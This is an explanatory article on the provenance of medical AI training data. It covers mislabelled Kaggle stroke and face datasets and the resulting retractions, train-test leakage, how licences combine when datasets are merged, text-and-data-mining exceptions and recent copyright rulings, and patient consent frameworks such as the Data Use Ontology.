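| Test set: labelled "stroke", really Bell's palsy | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Test set: healthy | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Hospital: stroke | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Hospital: Bell's palsy | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The model scores 193 out of 200 (96.5 per cent) on the test set. In the hospital it is right 15 times out of 200 (7.5 per cent) and misses 90 of the 100 strokes. The model behaves the same way in both places, but the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, so predictions that repeat the mistake count as correct. Testing on 20,000 photographs from the same collection would still give a score close to 96.5 per cent, and would only make the team more confident in it.

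The same reasoning applies to tables. If a program assigned strokes to made-up patients based on their age and blood sugar, a model could learn the program's formula, which would work just as well on the test rows.

Collins and colleagues say that evaluation data should share no patients with the training data and should represent the population in which doctors will use the model. Developers cannot meet the second condition if they don't know which population the data describe. Even real, documented data may not represent the right population. The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset holds 768 records of Pima women in Arizona from the late 1980s, and according to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71 per cent of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 used it for training. The same article cites drops of 0.06 to 0.11 in AUC when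 models built on such narrow groups were applied to patients from elsewhere. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the origin of the Pima data is documented, researchers can at least see why the models might not transfer.

### Retractions and removals

Journals had retracted seven (about one in eighteen) of the articles based on the two tables by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. Springer Nature, which publishes *Scientific Reports*, and MDPI had each published 11 of the flagged papers, and Elsevier had published nine. All three told Retraction Watch that they were investigating or would investigate. Barnett and Gibson want an expression of concern on every paper, and they want the online tools taken down until someone can confirm the provenance of the data.

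The photographs led to faster action, but on copyright rather than scientific grounds. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", without result. Barnett then matched four pictures to an earlier paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright. Kaggle had removed the dataset by July. Several of the dental pictures appear to show a minor, and Barnett pointed out that the consent covered a medical article, not circulation on the internet.

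*Scientific Reports* retracted the face-model paper on 29 June and removed its text to protect the people in the photographs. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the same collection. The old link to the collection now leads to an error page with no explanation. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it notifies the uploader after a removal, but did not answer a question about how it informs users.

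The stroke table is still online, and researchers still train models on it. Kaggle says neither table breaks its terms of service. When Gibson reported them, a representative replied that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data. That reply does not settle whether these two tables are synthetic. Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out how common the problem is, because two tables and a folder of photographs are too small a sample to show that.

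### Photographs of children

Publishers acted on a larger scale over another Kaggle dataset, made in 2019 by Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer. He downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half of them labelled as autistic, from what he described as websites devoted to autism. Researchers then trained models to tell the two groups apart.

Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter (*Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*) that nobody can confirm any of the labels without identifying each child. The photos also vary in angle and lighting, which would hide a real facial difference if one existed. Doctors diagnose autism by assessing behaviour. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia considers facial features a valid research subject, but thinks studying them requires consent and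 clinically confirmed diagnoses.

Piosenka had answered similar criticism on Kaggle by saying that the images were already public and that helping to detect autism early was ethical. But a good purpose does not make the labels correct, and parents who post a picture on a website have not agreed to its use in research.

Springer Nature identified 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters based on versions of the dataset. It had retracted all of them by March 2026 and planned to take down the text of all but one, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite the dataset, including 25 in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which said it was investigating. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) and its sister journals were also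 affected. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026), a JMIR news article, cites an expression of concern that one of the sister journals published in January.

Many of the papers appeared in computer science journals and conferences. According to MedicalBrief, Tim Kersjes, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, suggested that reviewers there may be less alert to ethics and privacy than those in psychiatry or paediatrics. This is probably part of the explanation, but *Scientific Reports*, which covers all the sciences, also published several of the stroke models.

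### How copies drift

Kaggle had removed Piosenka's dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive, and Springer Nature's team later found two apparent replicas that other Kaggle users had posted. Those disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, measured this kind of copying for the ISIC archive, a collection of skin images used in melanoma research. In May 2024 they counted 640 ISIC-related datasets on Kaggle, which together took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the 38 gigabytes of the original archive. Some users had cropped the images or added annotations, and several versions with around 13,000 downloads gave no source or licence. Similar names also caused mistakes. ACDC is a set of heart scans and ACDC-LungHP a set of lung tissue images, and someone had uploaded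 heart scans under the title "ACDC lung". Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, which affects its search ranking, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that a dataset could score 100 per cent with a provenance entry as vague as "uses internet sources".

Copies of the stroke table have changed in similar ways. For the IEEE DataPort copy, the creator removed the column of patient identifiers because it "did not add to insights" and replaced missing BMI values with the median. For another copy, the *Brain Stroke Prediction Dataset*, the uploader worked on predicting the missing values from the other columns. Filling in missing values makes it harder for people who download the data to notice anything odd, and without the identifiers it is harder to match rows between copies.

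New titles can also make a dataset look more reliable. The *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) was published in January 2026 on Mendeley Data, a research repository, with its own permanent identifier. Its description opens with the same sentences as a copy of the Kaggle table's description on the Healthcare Data Research Lab website. This does not prove that the records are the same, but it is a good reason to check. Another Mendeley upload, *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, merges stroke and heart disease tables from Kaggle and fills in missing values. The uploader writes that it "adheres to ethical standards", but merging tables of unknown origin does not show where their records came from.

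Merging datasets also causes problems when the sources overlap. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, teams combined public collections of chest scans and released them under new names. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, called these "Frankenstein datasets". A team could train on one collection and test on another without knowing that both contained the same patients. Some teams also took their healthy comparison images from young children, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. None of the 62 studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail produced a model fit for clinical use.

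The same patient can also appear in both the training and test sets when they come from a single dataset. Suppose that a skin collection has 1,000 photographs of 250 patients, four of each, and that the copy on Kaggle lacks the patient numbers. A team picks 200 photographs at random for testing and trains a model on the rest. The chance that a test photograph's patient has all three other photographs in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the test photographs show someone who is also in the training set. If the model is right about 98 per cent of patients in the training set and 70 per cent of new ones, it will score 97.8 per cent on the test but be right about only 70 per cent of a doctor's new patients. With the patient numbers, the team could have kept all of each patient's photographs in the same set. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found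 such numbers clearly reported for only 6 of the 10 medical datasets they reviewed, even in the original releases.

### Who notices

Creators who know their own data have caught some of these errors. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, describes finding three papers that tested EEG-based lie-detection models on Wolsink's open dataset, which contains no EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). A decision to retract came three days after a public comment. In August 2026 a journal asked Bishop to review a paper, and she recognised from its abstract a set of brain scans she had published herself, according to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026). Catching errors this way depends on luck, and the stroke and diabetes tables have no known creator who could object.

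Dominy reports a stricter proposal from Felix Ritchie, a specialist in data access at the University of the West of England. Ritchie wants a register of validated, ethical datasets, and he wants journals to refuse papers based on any others. His colleague Elizabeth Green warns against locking data away and points to DermAtlas, an open collection of skin conditions that helps doctors with very rare cases. A register would also take years to fill, and someone would have to pay for the checks.

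Gibson and colleagues ask only that journals and repositories make provenance reporting mandatory. An editor could start with a few TRIPOD+AI items, such as the source of the data, the dates and the ethics approval. Authors can still invent the answers, as some who used the stroke table seem to have done, but an editor who asked for the hospital's name could write to the hospital to check.

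## Licences and what they permit when datasets are combined

A good provenance record shows developers whose permission to ask for. How much permission they need depends on what anyone can own in the data, and with scientific data that is often less than the licence on the download page suggests.

### What can be owned in data

Copyright arises automatically when a person records an original work. It protects the work's expression but not the facts or ideas in it. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the rule in the United States, and European copyright law also excludes facts and ideas. A blood pressure of 142 over 90 is a fact, so copyright does not protect it. A radiologist's paragraph about a chest X-ray is probably original enough to be protected. The X-ray itself is a harder case, because the US Copyright Office treats medical X-ray images as works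 without a human author and will not register them, whereas German law protects even unoriginal photographs.

Copyright can also protect a dataset as a whole if its creator used some creativity to select or arrange the contents. A table of every patient admitted in 2019 would probably not qualify. Where copyright does apply, it covers the selection or arrangement but not the facts themselves.

The European Union has a second right, the database right, which was created in 1996 and requires no creativity. The United States has no equivalent. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it for 15 years. Money spent on creating the data does not count towards this investment, as the EU's highest court held in 2004 in a dispute over horse-racing lists. A laboratory that generates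 its own measurements may therefore lack the database right, while a company that gathers existing measurements from 50 hospitals may well have it.

Contracts can restrict the use of data that nobody owns. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU database law did not stop the airline Ryanair from using its website terms to limit the copying of flight data, even if neither copyright nor the database right applied. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the MIMIC agreement binds a researcher who signs it but not a stranger who finds a leaked copy of the data. Companies can also protect unpublished data as trade secrets.

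### What the common licences permit

A licence can grant only the rights that the licensor holds, so a Creative Commons licence on a table of bare facts may impose no duties in the United States.

| Licence | Permits | Requires or forbids | Unclear for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Any use | Nothing | Little, if the licensor really held the rights |
| CC BY | Any use, including commercial | Credit when sharing the material | Whether sharing a model counts as sharing the material |
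| CC BY-NC | Non-commercial use | Credit; no commercial use | Whether a university's model can later go into a product |
| CC BY-SA | Any use, including commercial | Credit; anyone who shares an adaptation must use the same licence | Whether a model is an adaptation |
| ODbL | Any use, including commercial | Credit; anyone who publishes a derived database must keep it under the ODbL | Whether a model is a derived database |
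| Custom research-only terms | Usually non-commercial research | Often no passing on of the data | Often whether the trained model can be shared |

The non-commercial licence excludes uses that are "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This condition depends on the use rather than the type of user, so a hospital can breach it and a company can comply with it. A hospital that trains a triage model for its own research probably complies, but it is much less clear how the condition applies if a start-up buys that model two years later.

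The Open Database License (ODbL), which the map project OpenStreetMap uses, dates from 2009. It distinguishes a derived database from a "produced work", such as a printed map. Anyone who publishes an altered copy of the database must license it under the ODbL, but the maker of a map can choose other terms and need only add a notice. The licence's examples of produced works include images, text and sounds, but not models. Developers can choose the terms for model weights if the weights count as a produced work, but not if they count as a derived database.

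Many people also attach software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 to data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers most of these a poor fit because they were written for code. Some data owners have started to write terms for model training, such as NVIDIA's Data Agreement for Model Training, a contract between the company and whoever receives the data.

### The rule for combining sources

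To combine licences, it helps to sort their terms into permissions, duties and prohibitions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, used this scheme to build software that detects licence conflicts. For a dataset merged from several sources:

```
permitted uses = the uses that every source permits (intersection)
duties         = the duties that any source imposes (union)
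```

The merge fails if one source imposes a duty that another source prohibits.

Suppose a team wants to merge three hypothetical sets of ECG recordings into one cleaned table and train a model on it to detect irregular heart rhythms. Set A has 10,000 recordings under CC BY, set B has 6,000 under CC BY-NC, and set C has 4,000 under CC BY-SA. Assume copyright or the database right covers all three.

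Inside the laboratory, the team can use all 20,000 recordings for non-commercial research, because that is the one use all three licences permit. The duties to give credit and to share alike apply only when the team shares something. Publishing the merged table would create a conflict, because Set C requires it to carry CC BY-SA, which would allow anyone to use it commercially, and Set B forbids that.

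| Sources merged | Recordings | Commercial use | Licence for the published table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16,000 | No | Non-commercial, with credit to both |
| A and C | 14,000 | Yes | CC BY-SA, with credit to both |
| B and C | 10,000 | No | None satisfies both |
| A, B and C | 20,000 | No | None satisfies all three |

The team therefore has to drop B or C before publishing, unless the owner of either one gives separate permission, which an owner can always do. Instead of publishing the merged data, the team could release a script that downloads the three sets from their original hosts and merges them on the user's computer.

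Two licences that permit commercial use can also conflict. If B were under the ODbL instead, every source would permit commercial use, but the ODbL would require the merged database to stay under the ODbL, CC BY-SA would require it to carry CC BY-SA, and neither licence can substitute for the other. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage datasets often handle such conflicts by replacing the share-alike terms, sometimes with looser ones.

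When datasets are combined, a source without a licence is a bigger problem than one with a strict licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, includes a notice from a merged dataset. Some parts are under CC0 and MIT, and others come from public datasets with no explicit licence, so the maintainers release the whole "for research and non-commercial use only". But if the unlicensed parts are under copyright, their owners have not permitted research use either, and the maintainers cannot grant that permission by adding a restriction.

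### How often the labels are wrong

The combination rule works only if the sources' licences are labelled correctly. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts, made the first large check of these labels in 2023, and a journal version led by Shayne Longpre followed in 2024. Mahari, Longpre and colleagues examined 44 popular collections of text used to refine language models, which contained 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code and in the dataset's paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several, they applied the strictest.

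The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. The annotators cut that to about 30 per cent by searching by hand, so most of the missing licences existed but were not recorded on the sites. Of the 432 datasets whose creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face showed 122 (28 per cent) as open to commercial use and another 217 (50 per cent) as having no licence. Mahari and colleagues think the main cause is that contributors mistake the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

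CC BY-SA 4.0, one of the hardest licences to combine with others, was the most common in the collection, at 15.7 per cent. Another 12.3 per cent fell under OpenAI's terms of use because the creators had generated text with its models. OpenAI forbids customers to build competing models from that output. Its terms are a contract, so people disagree about whether they bind someone who only downloads the dataset.

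The audit relied on what creators said about their own datasets and did not check whether they had the right to license them. Only 3.2 per cent of the sources were biomedical, so the percentages may not apply to clinical data. However, a hospital dataset's licence is no better protected when someone reposts the dataset on the same sites.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built an AI system called NEXUS that traces a dataset back to the datasets and other works that went into it, reads the terms of each and scores the legal risk. The worst score in the chain counts, for the same reason that the ECG team could not ignore set B. The system covered 17,429 datasets and other items and 8,072 sets of licence terms. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licence seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21 per cent) still did once the system had taken their sources into account.

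Kim and colleagues report that the system was more accurate, faster and cheaper than human experts. Their employer, LG, offers NEXUS as a compliance database, so it has an interest in that result, and no court has tested the scores. A conservative scoring rule would also produce a low figure. But even if the true share of datasets without a hidden problem were twice as high, more than half of the datasets that appear to allow commercial use would have a problem that their own label did not show.

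A team at Queen's University in Canada has since traced licences into models and the applications built on them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines permissive licences, which allow almost any use but usually require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. The team found that 96.5 per cent of datasets labelled with a permissive licence did not include its full text, so a developer who wants to comply often has no licence text to pass on.

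Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Share-alike terms survived to the application in 4.7 per cent of the chains that began with them, compared with 95.1 per cent for permissive terms. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

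The problem is concentrated in a few datasets, which makes it easier to fix than the totals suggest. The top 10 per cent of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. If the owners of a few datasets such as ImageNet-1K, which has no declared licence on Hugging Face, clarified their terms, thousands of applications would benefit. However, the study could cover only the 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face whose makers declare their training data, so nobody knows whether the other 93 per cent are better or worse.

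### When a developer needs no licence

Some laws include text-and-data-mining exceptions, which allow people to copy protected works for computer analysis, whatever the licence states. EU Directive 2019/790 provides two such exceptions. Both cover copyright and the database right, and both require lawful access to the material. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations".

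Article 3 covers text and data mining for scientific research by research organisations, including universities and hospitals that carry out research, and by cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract clause that forbids the mining is unenforceable against these users. They can also keep the copies, stored securely, so that others can verify the results.

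Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to mine data for any purpose. Users can keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires, and owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A drug company could therefore mine an openly published dataset under Article 4 unless the owner had reserved the rights, while a university could mine it in either case.

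| Law | Who benefits | Commercial use | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research and heritage institutions | Scientific research only | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Yes, by reserving rights |
| United Kingdom | Anyone with lawful access | No, non-commercial research only | No |
| Japan | Anyone | Yes | No formal opt-out, but the use must not unreasonably harm the owner |
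| Singapore | Anyone with lawful access | Yes | No |
| United States | Anyone who can show fair use | Sometimes | No formal opt-out; courts decide case by case |

Japan's limit matters for research data. The government's example of unreasonable harm is copying a database that its owner already sells for data analysis.

None of these laws gives anyone access to a closed dataset or removes duties under privacy law. A hospital that mines published articles under Article 3 still needs a separate legal basis to use patients' records.

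Opting out is harder in practice than the EU's rule suggests. Lee and colleagues studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links to online images with captions. They estimate that about 122 million of the English-language samples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata. Different methods found largely different samples, so a filter that checks only one place misses most of them. Of the samples from the 50 most common web domains, 60 per cent came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. Some sites also use robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated programs should avoid.

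A copyright notice only announces that a work is protected, so it is not an opt-out. Whether a sentence in a website's terms counts as machine-readable is disputed. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief paid for by Meta, defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise but argues that it needs a standard format. Meta would gain from narrow rules on what counts as a valid opt-out, but copyright owners would also benefit from knowing which wording works. Until a standard exists, the safest course for a data steward is to put the opt-out in several places, including the website's terms, robots.txt and the dataset's metadata file.

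### Recent rulings that bear on research data

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a claim by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, the non-profit group that created LAION-5B. According to the law firm REVERA, the court accepted that compiling a dataset was mining for non-commercial scientific research under Article 3. It left open how Article 4 applies to commercial users. The exception covers LAION's own copying, so a company that later downloads the pictures from LAION's list needs its own legal basis.

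*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. A Hungarian publisher objects to the chatbot Gemini's use of its news articles. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, which is summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles, but adds that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

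Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. A dataset that someone has reposted without permission could raise the same problem. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, and Szpunar (2026) reserves the right in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* to refine some of these views in later cases.

US courts apply fair use, a general defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Two California judges ruled on AI training with books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won, largely because the authors suing it offered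 little evidence of harm to their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before the judges.

*Bartz* is a strong argument for keeping provenance records. Many developers had trained on Books3, which contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT licence label. The label gave them no protection because whoever attached it had no right to license the books.

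For scientific datasets, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* may matter more. Ross trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, whose editors write short summaries of points of law. These summaries are closer to a radiologist's annotations than a novel is. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). That title is too broad, since Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to say this was not a generative AI case, although lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in those cases soon.

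Mahari and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023, when they expected fair use to be a weaker defence for datasets made specifically for machine learning. A developer who trains on such a dataset uses it for the purpose its creators intended, which is not true of training on a novel. If other courts agree, a company that copies a rival's expert annotations will have more trouble defending itself than one that trained on lawfully bought novels. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concluded in November that the courts had not settled the wider question.

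### Whether licence terms follow the data into the weights

Jewitt and colleagues treat the share-alike term as lost when a model trained on a share-alike dataset has no share-alike label. The missing label does not necessarily breach the licence. The share-alike condition in CC BY-SA applies to adaptations that someone shares, so it binds the developer only if the trained model is an adaptation of its training data.

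One argument for saying yes is that weights can contain copies. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, points out that models do not store text or images as a hard drive does, but can sometimes reproduce training material exactly when prompted. In November 2025 a Munich court accepted this argument in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, so the weights contained copies, and that the mining exception did not cover them.

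Another argument starts with the copying that happens before and during training. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that training may involve acts of reproduction under EU law. If a developer needs permission for those copies, the owner can attach conditions to it, including some on the resulting model. A further argument is that people choose share-alike terms to stop others from taking their work and closing off the improved version, which a developer who trains a closed model on that work seems to do.

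However, a model mostly learns patterns, and nobody has copyright in patterns or facts. In the same month as the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two courts applied different laws to different evidence. In Munich, simple prompts brought out the lyrics. Much may therefore depend on whether a particular model has memorised a particular work, which can be tested. Even if a model has memorised a table of blood pressures, those are facts, which copyright does not protect.

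The licences themselves partly support this side. Under Creative Commons 4.0 licences, users do not have to comply with the terms where an exception or fair use applies. If Szpunar is right about Article 4, a company that trains lawfully under it would have no share-alike obligation for that training, although it could still face a claim over copies left in the weights. Following every licence would also be impractical. A model trained on the ODbL and CC BY-SA versions of the ECG data would have to carry both licences, so its developers could never lawfully release it.

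Some copyright scholars worry about the wider effects of requiring permission. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or get a fair share.

For now, the case that a model automatically inherits the licence terms of its training data is weak for models trained on measurements and stronger for models that can reproduce text or images. A data steward does not need to wait for the courts, because a contract can cover any model trained on the data, whether or not the weights are a copy. But the contract binds only the person who signed it, so someone who receives the weights later has agreed to nothing unless the contract obliges the signer to pass the terms on.

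The ECG team faces the same uncertainty if it wants to sell its model. It has to leave out set B unless an exception applies, because training a commercial product on it would break the non-commercial condition. If it also wants to avoid any dispute about share-alike, it has to leave out set C and train on the remaining 10,000 of its 20,000 recordings.

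## Consent and whether it covers AI training

Even with permission from the owners of all three ECG sets, the heart-rhythm team would need to know what the patients had agreed to. Sometimes nobody asked the patients for consent, and then the team needs a law or an ethics board that allows the research without it.

### Four kinds of consent

Specific consent covers one named study. Tiered consent lets people accept or refuse each item on a list, such as research on other diseases or use by companies. Broad consent covers a wide class of future research, usually on the understanding that a committee will review each project. Dynamic consent works through a website or app, where participants read about new projects and can change their answers over the years.

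Suppose a hospital recorded the brain activity of 1,000 people with epilepsy, and a developer now wants to train a model on the recordings.

| Consent | What the patients agreed to | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study of seizure detection | Nothing outside that study without asking again |
| Tiered | All 1,000 accept epilepsy research, 700 any medical research, 400 commercial use as well | Train a medical model on 700 recordings, or a commercial one on 400 |
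| Broad | Future research on health and disease | Train a medical model if the reviewers agree; a general-purpose model is disputed |
| Dynamic | Epilepsy research, with later requests through an app | Ask everyone about the new model and train on those who accept |

Tiered consent works only if the hospital keeps each person's answers with the recording. If a merge loses the answers, the developer has to limit all 1,000 recordings to epilepsy research, the only use everyone accepted. Dynamic consent works less well as people stop replying. If 450 of the 1,000 answer and 400 say yes, the developer has 400 recordings from people who may differ from the rest in age or health.

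Since 2018 the US federal rules on human research have recognised broad consent for identifiable data. If a person refuses it, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for that person's data. But a hospital that never asks for broad consent can still apply for a waiver, which gives hospitals a reason not to ask.

### Reuse without asking

Under the same federal rules, an ethics board may waive consent if the research carries minimal risk, does not harm the patients' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The last condition is easy to meet for a collection like MIMIC-CXR, which covers more than 60,000 emergency patients, many of them hard to trace. A developer under a waiver may use the data as the board approved, within the steward's terms.

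Under HIPAA, a hospital can share patient records without consent if it first de-identifies them. It can do this by removing the 18 listed identifiers or by having an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. HIPAA then no longer restricts who receives the records or how they are used, so the hospital may sell them to a company that trains commercial models. HIPAA does not require the hospital to tell patients or let them object.

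The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is harder to avoid because it applies as long as someone holding the data could reasonably link them to a person, and removing names often does not prevent this. A developer needs a legal basis for using the data and, for health data, an additional ground, such as explicit consent or a national law on research. The GDPR makes reuse easier for scientific research, including privately funded work. It treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, provided that there are safeguards, and it accepts consent to an area of research. A company could therefore train a model under these provisions, but it would probably need a new legal basis to run the model as a product.

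Under an opt-out system, people are presumed to agree unless they object. NHS patients in England can register a national opt-out from the use of their confidential information for research and planning, and the European Health Data Space will give EU patients a similar right. The English opt-out does not cover data classed as anonymous, so a training set may still include records from people who have opted out.

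### Consent in machine-readable form

Applications for controlled data usually go to a data access committee, whose members compare the research plan with the consent form. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets international standards for genomic data, created the Data Use Ontology (DUO) so that software could do much of this comparison.

DUO is a set of standard codes. One code gives the main permission. GRU allows any research, HMB only health, medical or biomedical research, and DS only research on a named disease. Other codes add conditions. NPU limits use to non-profit organisations, IRB requires ethics approval, and NMDS rules out general methods research, such as developing software or algorithms. The steward attaches the codes to the dataset, and the applicant describes the project by answering structured questions. The program approves a request if:

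```
the purpose falls within the main permission
AND the request meets every added condition
```

Suppose 4,000 people gave genetic data for cardiovascular research by non-profit organisations with ethics approval. The dataset's codes are DS (cardiovascular disease), NPU (non-profit use only) and IRB (ethics approval required). A university sends two requests, both with ethics approval.

| Code | Model that predicts atrial fibrillation | General-purpose model of the human genome |
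|---|---|---|
| DS (cardiovascular disease) | Pass: atrial fibrillation is a cardiovascular disease | Fail: the purpose covers every disease and trait |
| NPU | Pass | Pass |
| IRB | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Approved | Refused |

The program can identify atrial fibrillation as a qualifying disease because the disease names come from a catalogue that arranges diseases in a hierarchy. The NPU check tests only whether the applicant is a non-profit body, so the university passes even if it plans to publish the weights of the general-purpose model, which any company could then download.

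If the same dataset had the code GRU, the second request would pass too. The program would be relying on a code that someone chose, perhaps years before general-purpose models existed, without working out whether the participants' consent extends to such a model.

Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, compared this kind of matching with human review. They used the Data Use Oversight System, software from the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts. They expressed 118 of 123 sets of consent limits (96 per cent) and all 52 research proposals in DUO codes. The software reached the same decision as the committee in every case. The researchers also found that requests to the main US genomic archive had grown exponentially since 2006, faster than committees could process them by hand.

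The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and covered only a selection of datasets from the institute's own repository. If each proposal counts as one decision, a program that disagreed with the committee on one request in 20 would still have about a 7 per cent chance of matching it on all 52. Agreement with a committee also does not show that the participants would have consented. The program can save committee members time by handling routine requests, so that they can spend their meetings on the difficult ones.

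*The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes the DUO standard, whose codes stewards had by then applied to more than 200,000 datasets. The European Genome-phenome Archive, a large repository of controlled-access genetic data, uses the codes to label its access policies.

### Whether "future research" covers a general-purpose model

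In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) examine whether consent covers training AI models on recordings of brain activity. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

Hanley and colleagues begin their argument with a change in how models are trained. Older models learned from labelled examples, so a developer with recordings marked "seizure" or "non-seizure" could build little except a seizure detector. Participants who gave broad consent could not foresee every study, but the labels kept later uses close to the original one, which Hanley and colleagues call a "structural protection". A brain foundation model needs no labels. During training, the developer hides short stretches of a recording and the model learns to predict them from what comes before and after. It can then be adapted to almost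 any task that involves brain signals, and neither the participants nor the developer can list those tasks in advance.

Hanley and colleagues follow one hypothetical recording through such a model. A participant agrees to the use of de-identified data in future research. A research team trains a model for clinical diagnosis, which Hanley and colleagues think may be reasonable. The team then publishes the model, and companies build medical products on it. A surveillance firm downloads the model to monitor employees' stress and attention at work. Each step is technically easy, and no one contacts the participant again.

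Developers also mix recordings that people gave on very different terms. Emotiv, a neurotechnology company, trained a model on a public collection from Temple University Hospital together with its own proprietary data. Hanley and colleagues propose three safeguards until better rules exist:

- New consent forms should state that developers may use the data to train general-purpose models, and that later uses may be commercial or non-medical.
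- Developers should check the original terms of older datasets, and should not use those that never contemplated such training unless they have further authorisation or a robust justification.
- Where datasets come with different terms, the strictest should apply to all of them as an interim default.

The third proposal resembles the rule for combining licences. By default, the strictest terms attached to any of the data would govern the whole model. Suppose a developer has 50,000 hours of recordings from a meditation app whose users accepted almost any use, 10,000 hours from epilepsy patients who agreed to medical research, and 2,000 hours from a memory study that allowed only non-commercial research on treatments. The memory study's terms would govern the whole model, although it supplied only about 3 per cent of the data. The developer could avoid this by leaving the study out. If many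 developers did the same, the models would lack data from the people who set the firmest limits and would miss whatever is distinctive about their condition.

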